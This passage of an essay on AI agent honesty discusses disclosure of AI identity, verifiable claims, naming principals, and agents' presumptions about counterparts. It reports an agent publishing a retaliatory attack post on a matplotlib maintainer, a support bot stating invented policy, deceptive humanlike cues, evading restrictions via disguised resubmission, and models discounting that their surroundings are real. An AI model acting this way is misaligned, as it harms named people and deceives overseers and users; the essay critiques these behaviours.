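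Finally, an agent can mislead people without making a false statement. It can pause as if it were looking for a file, add a typo or mention the weather outside its window. The remark about the weather implies something false, but few people would call it a denial of being an AI. These cues may affect even people who know they are talking to an AI. Research that Gausen and colleagues cite suggests that a synthetic voice makes a system seem more human than text does, even when users know it is artificial.

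An honest agent can still sound natural. A clear, pleasant voice is easier to understand, and a friendly tone may help an anxious caller. One way to judge a humanlike feature is to ask whether it would still be useful if everyone knew the agent was an AI. This test allows a natural voice but rules out mentioning a lunch break that never happened. A short delay before a reply could pass or fail, depending on whether it gives people time to read or only imitates typing.

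The argument from universal suspicion weakens the case for frequent reminders, because people who already know that an agent is an AI learn nothing from a tenth notice. But it does not justify false denials. In the simple model given earlier, the disclosure penalty shrinks as more people presume they are dealing with an AI, so a company that defends concealment because everyone already knows should expect to lose little by being honest.

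### What an agent can offer instead of asking for trust

An agent that has disclosed that it is an AI still has to show that its information is correct and that someone takes responsibility for it. Saying it is honest does not help, since a dishonest agent can say the same. It can do better by making its claims easy to check.

If Cursor had required its support bot, "Sam", to link every policy claim to a published policy, the bot would have had nothing to link to, and the mistake might have been caught before the email went out. A bank's agent could give a reference number and suggest that the customer call the number printed on their card. Customers are safer using a channel they already trust, because a scammer can also supply a convincing link or phone number.

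Not everyone has to check. Suppose that a false claim brings its maker a gain G from each person who accepts it, that a share v of people check, and that each check which exposes the lie costs the maker K. Lying pays on average only if

(1 − v)G > vK

Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful lie gains £50 (G) and a lie that is caught costs £200 (K). Lying stops being profitable once a fifth of people check. But if nobody can find out who runs the agent, K may be close to zero, and lying is then profitable unless nearly everyone checks. An agent should therefore name its principal, the person or company it acts for, so that someone bears the cost if a check exposes a lie.

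A dishonest agent can name a respectable company, so the name is most useful when people can confirm the claim on the company's own website or through an official register. In a negotiation, an honest agent should also state what it has authority to agree to. Otherwise, a seller may haggle for three days before learning that the client must approve the price, and that time is wasted even if everything the agent said was true.

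An agent can also transfer callers to a human. This is valuable when a claim is hard to check or a caller doesn't want to deal with an AI, but it is the most expensive option for the company. An honest agent should say how long the wait will be, or that nobody is available, instead of promising a "supervisor" who is really another AI with a different name. Callers may suspect the human too, as call-centre workers have found, so the agent could first give the caller a reference number that the worker will repeat.

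None of this requires people to give up their suspicion. A customer can stay convinced that the agent is unreliable, check the refund rule on the company's website and still get the refund. An agent that pressed the customer to keep talking, or treated a request to verify something as an insult, would be behaving like a swindler.

### When people refuse an agent's work

Agents that disclose they are AIs are sometimes excluded for it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh refused a matplotlib code contribution from MJ Rathbun, an agent that had been open about being an AI. Rathbun's blog post attacking Shambaugh shows that an agent can be honest about its identity and still treat people badly.

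The agent may have had some grounds for complaint. If the code worked, matplotlib's users missed out on an improvement. People also often criticise open-source projects in public.

But the maintainers have to look after the code long after its author has gone, so they have good reason to decide whose contributions they accept. They may want to save their time for contributors who can answer questions next year, or keep easy tasks for people who are learning. An agent cannot refute these reasons by showing that its code works, because they don't depend on whether it does.

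The two sides were also unequal. An agent can produce a hundred angry posts with almost no effort, while the person they name has to read them, answer them and perhaps explain them to a future employer. Shambaugh's name and reputation were at risk, but the agent's operator was hidden. A human programmer who published the same attack would have risked their own reputation too.

DiResta's distinction between carrying out a task and making decisions in someone's place matters here. If the operator ordered the post, the operator used the agent to attack someone anonymously. If the agent decided on its own to publish it, the agent went far beyond submitting code. In either case, an honest agent should not have published a personal attack, and it should have sought its operator's approval before publishing anything about a named person.

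An agent in this position could still ask once whether the refusal concerned the code or the project's policy, and supply a test result if the maintainer had misunderstood the code. It could also report the refusal to its operator, who could raise the matter under their own name. Open-source licences allow people to publish a modified version of a program, so the operator could also share the improvement without forcing it on anyone.

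The agent should not resubmit the code through an account that looks human, because that would be deceptive. Mowshowitz notes that under the updated Model Spec, OpenAI's models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The same principle would rule out asking another agent or a hired person to submit the code while hiding its origin.

Retaliation also makes matters worse for other agents. Maintainers who expect an attack after refusing an AI have a reason to ban all AIs, much as r/opensource banned AI projects. But a project that refuses every disclosed AI and cannot detect hidden ones rewards concealment. The project could reduce that incentive by explaining how an AI's operator may contribute, for example by reviewing the AI's code and taking responsibility for it.

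### What an agent should presume about others

Agents also have to presume something about their counterparts. OpenAI points out that a model inside another company's application cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Even a message in the place meant for users may be a document or other data that a program inserted. A person may or may not be reading the model's answers.

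Experiments suggest that such presumptions change how models behave. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four language models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. The models were told either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. The label changed how much they cooperated, but whether they cooperated more or less depended on their instructions. The games were artificial, but the results resemble those of the experiments in which people cooperated less because of a label.

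*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to get closest to two-thirds of the average. Players who expect everyone to reason perfectly should choose zero. Of 28 models, 21 changed their strategy depending on how their opponents were described, and these generally treated people as less rational than AI systems. That can be sensible in this game, since real people tend to choose numbers well above zero. But an AI agent on a support line would do harm by assuming that a human customer's complaint was more likely to be a mistake than the same complaint from another company's software.

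If two copies of a model have the same instructions and information, each has some reason to expect the other to choose as it does, which can favour cooperation. But any counterpart can claim to be a copy, so an agent that becomes more generous on hearing this claim would be easy for deceivers to exploit.

Models may also favour AI without knowing who their counterpart is. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between products, academic papers and films from descriptions written by people or by AI. The models tended to choose the options AI had described. Human raters preferred these descriptions less strongly, so better writing alone is unlikely to explain the models' choices.

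The models may have favored model-written text because its style was familiar, without identifying who wrote it. Either way, if customers' AI agents choose suppliers, a baker who writes their own plain description could lose orders to one who has a model write it. An honest purchasing agent can reduce this problem by comparing prices, ingredients and delivery times in a fixed format before it reads any descriptions.

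### Why the mistakes are unequal

The threshold given earlier for people also applies to agents. The more harm it would do to treat a person as a machine, the surer an agent should be that its counterpart is a machine before treating it as one.

An agent that mistakes a person for a machine may ignore signs of distress, send unreadable data or test a manipulative argument on them. The opposite mistake usually wastes some computing time and leads to a little unneeded politeness. If the first mistake is 100 times as harmful, the agent should treat its counterpart as a machine only when it is more than 99% sure.

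This argument applies to care and honesty, but not to everything an agent might grant. A ticket seller that limits each person to two tickets could lose its whole stock to one buyer's software if its agent assumed that every customer was human. Mistaking a scammer's bot for a lonely person could also be expensive. An agent can be considerate towards any counterpart and still avoid most of these losses by asking for proof before it releases money, private data or something reserved for people.

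An agent can also misjudge whether its whole surroundings are real. Developers often test agents in simulated companies with invented customers, so an agent may suspect that a real customer is part of a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent that treats real people as invented may harm them, whereas treating invented people as real does little harm and gives developers a better idea of how the agent would behave outside the simulation.

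The updated Model Spec includes a root rule that a model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz approves of the idea but argues that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects.

The exception for explicit instructions is another weakness, because the person giving the instruction may be wrong. A tester may believe that a customer database is fake when someone has connected the real one. An agent that finds recent payments and gets replies from people who sound confused should stop and ask before it changes anything, since asking delays the tester by only a few minutes if the database is fake.
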